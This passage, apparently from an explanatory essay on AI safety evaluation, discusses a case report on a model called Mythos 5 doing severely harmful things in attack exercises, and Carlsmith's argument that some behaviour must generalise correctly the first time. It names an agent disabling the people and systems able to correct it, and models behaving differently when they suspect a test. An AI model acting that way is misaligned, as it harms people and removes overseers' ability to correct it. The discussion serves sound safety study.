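A case report like this cannot establish how often such behaviour occurs. The four incidents comprise seven runs, which Anthropic found by searching for harm, and in every run the model's task was to attack something. The restarted runs began partway through a transcript, so the model may have been continuing what it had already started. In full simulations of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. However, the auditing system was trying to provoke harm, and a model that said it was in a simulation was correct. The transcripts also cannot show what a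 model believed, because its written reasoning may be incomplete and its answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording.

### Behaviour that has to be right the first time

Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the incidents, because none combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company later added such a test. Much of machine learning improves by correcting mistakes after they happen. DAgger and the maze experiments, for example, relied on mistakes that did no lasting harm.

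Carlsmith points out that some behaviour has to generalise correctly the first time. If an agent has a real opportunity to disable the people and systems that could correct it, and takes it, developers may be unable to add that mistake to the next training set. They also cannot safely create the same opportunity as a test, so they have to rely on situations in which a failure would do little harm and hope that good behaviour carries over to the one in which a failure would be disastrous.

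This requires far more testing than is usual. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests the rate could be 0.1%, and an agent with that rate would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 real opportunities. Keeping the chance of any failure in those 10,000 opportunities below 1% would require a rate of about one in a million, and confirming that rate would take about three million clean tests.

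Even three million tests would be enough only if they came from the same distribution as the real opportunities. A harmless test must differ from a dangerous opportunity at least in that nothing irreversible can happen. A model that notices this difference may behave better in the test because it suspects that someone is watching, which makes the results look too good. Or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. The danger in that case is that the model will mistake a real opportunity for a test.
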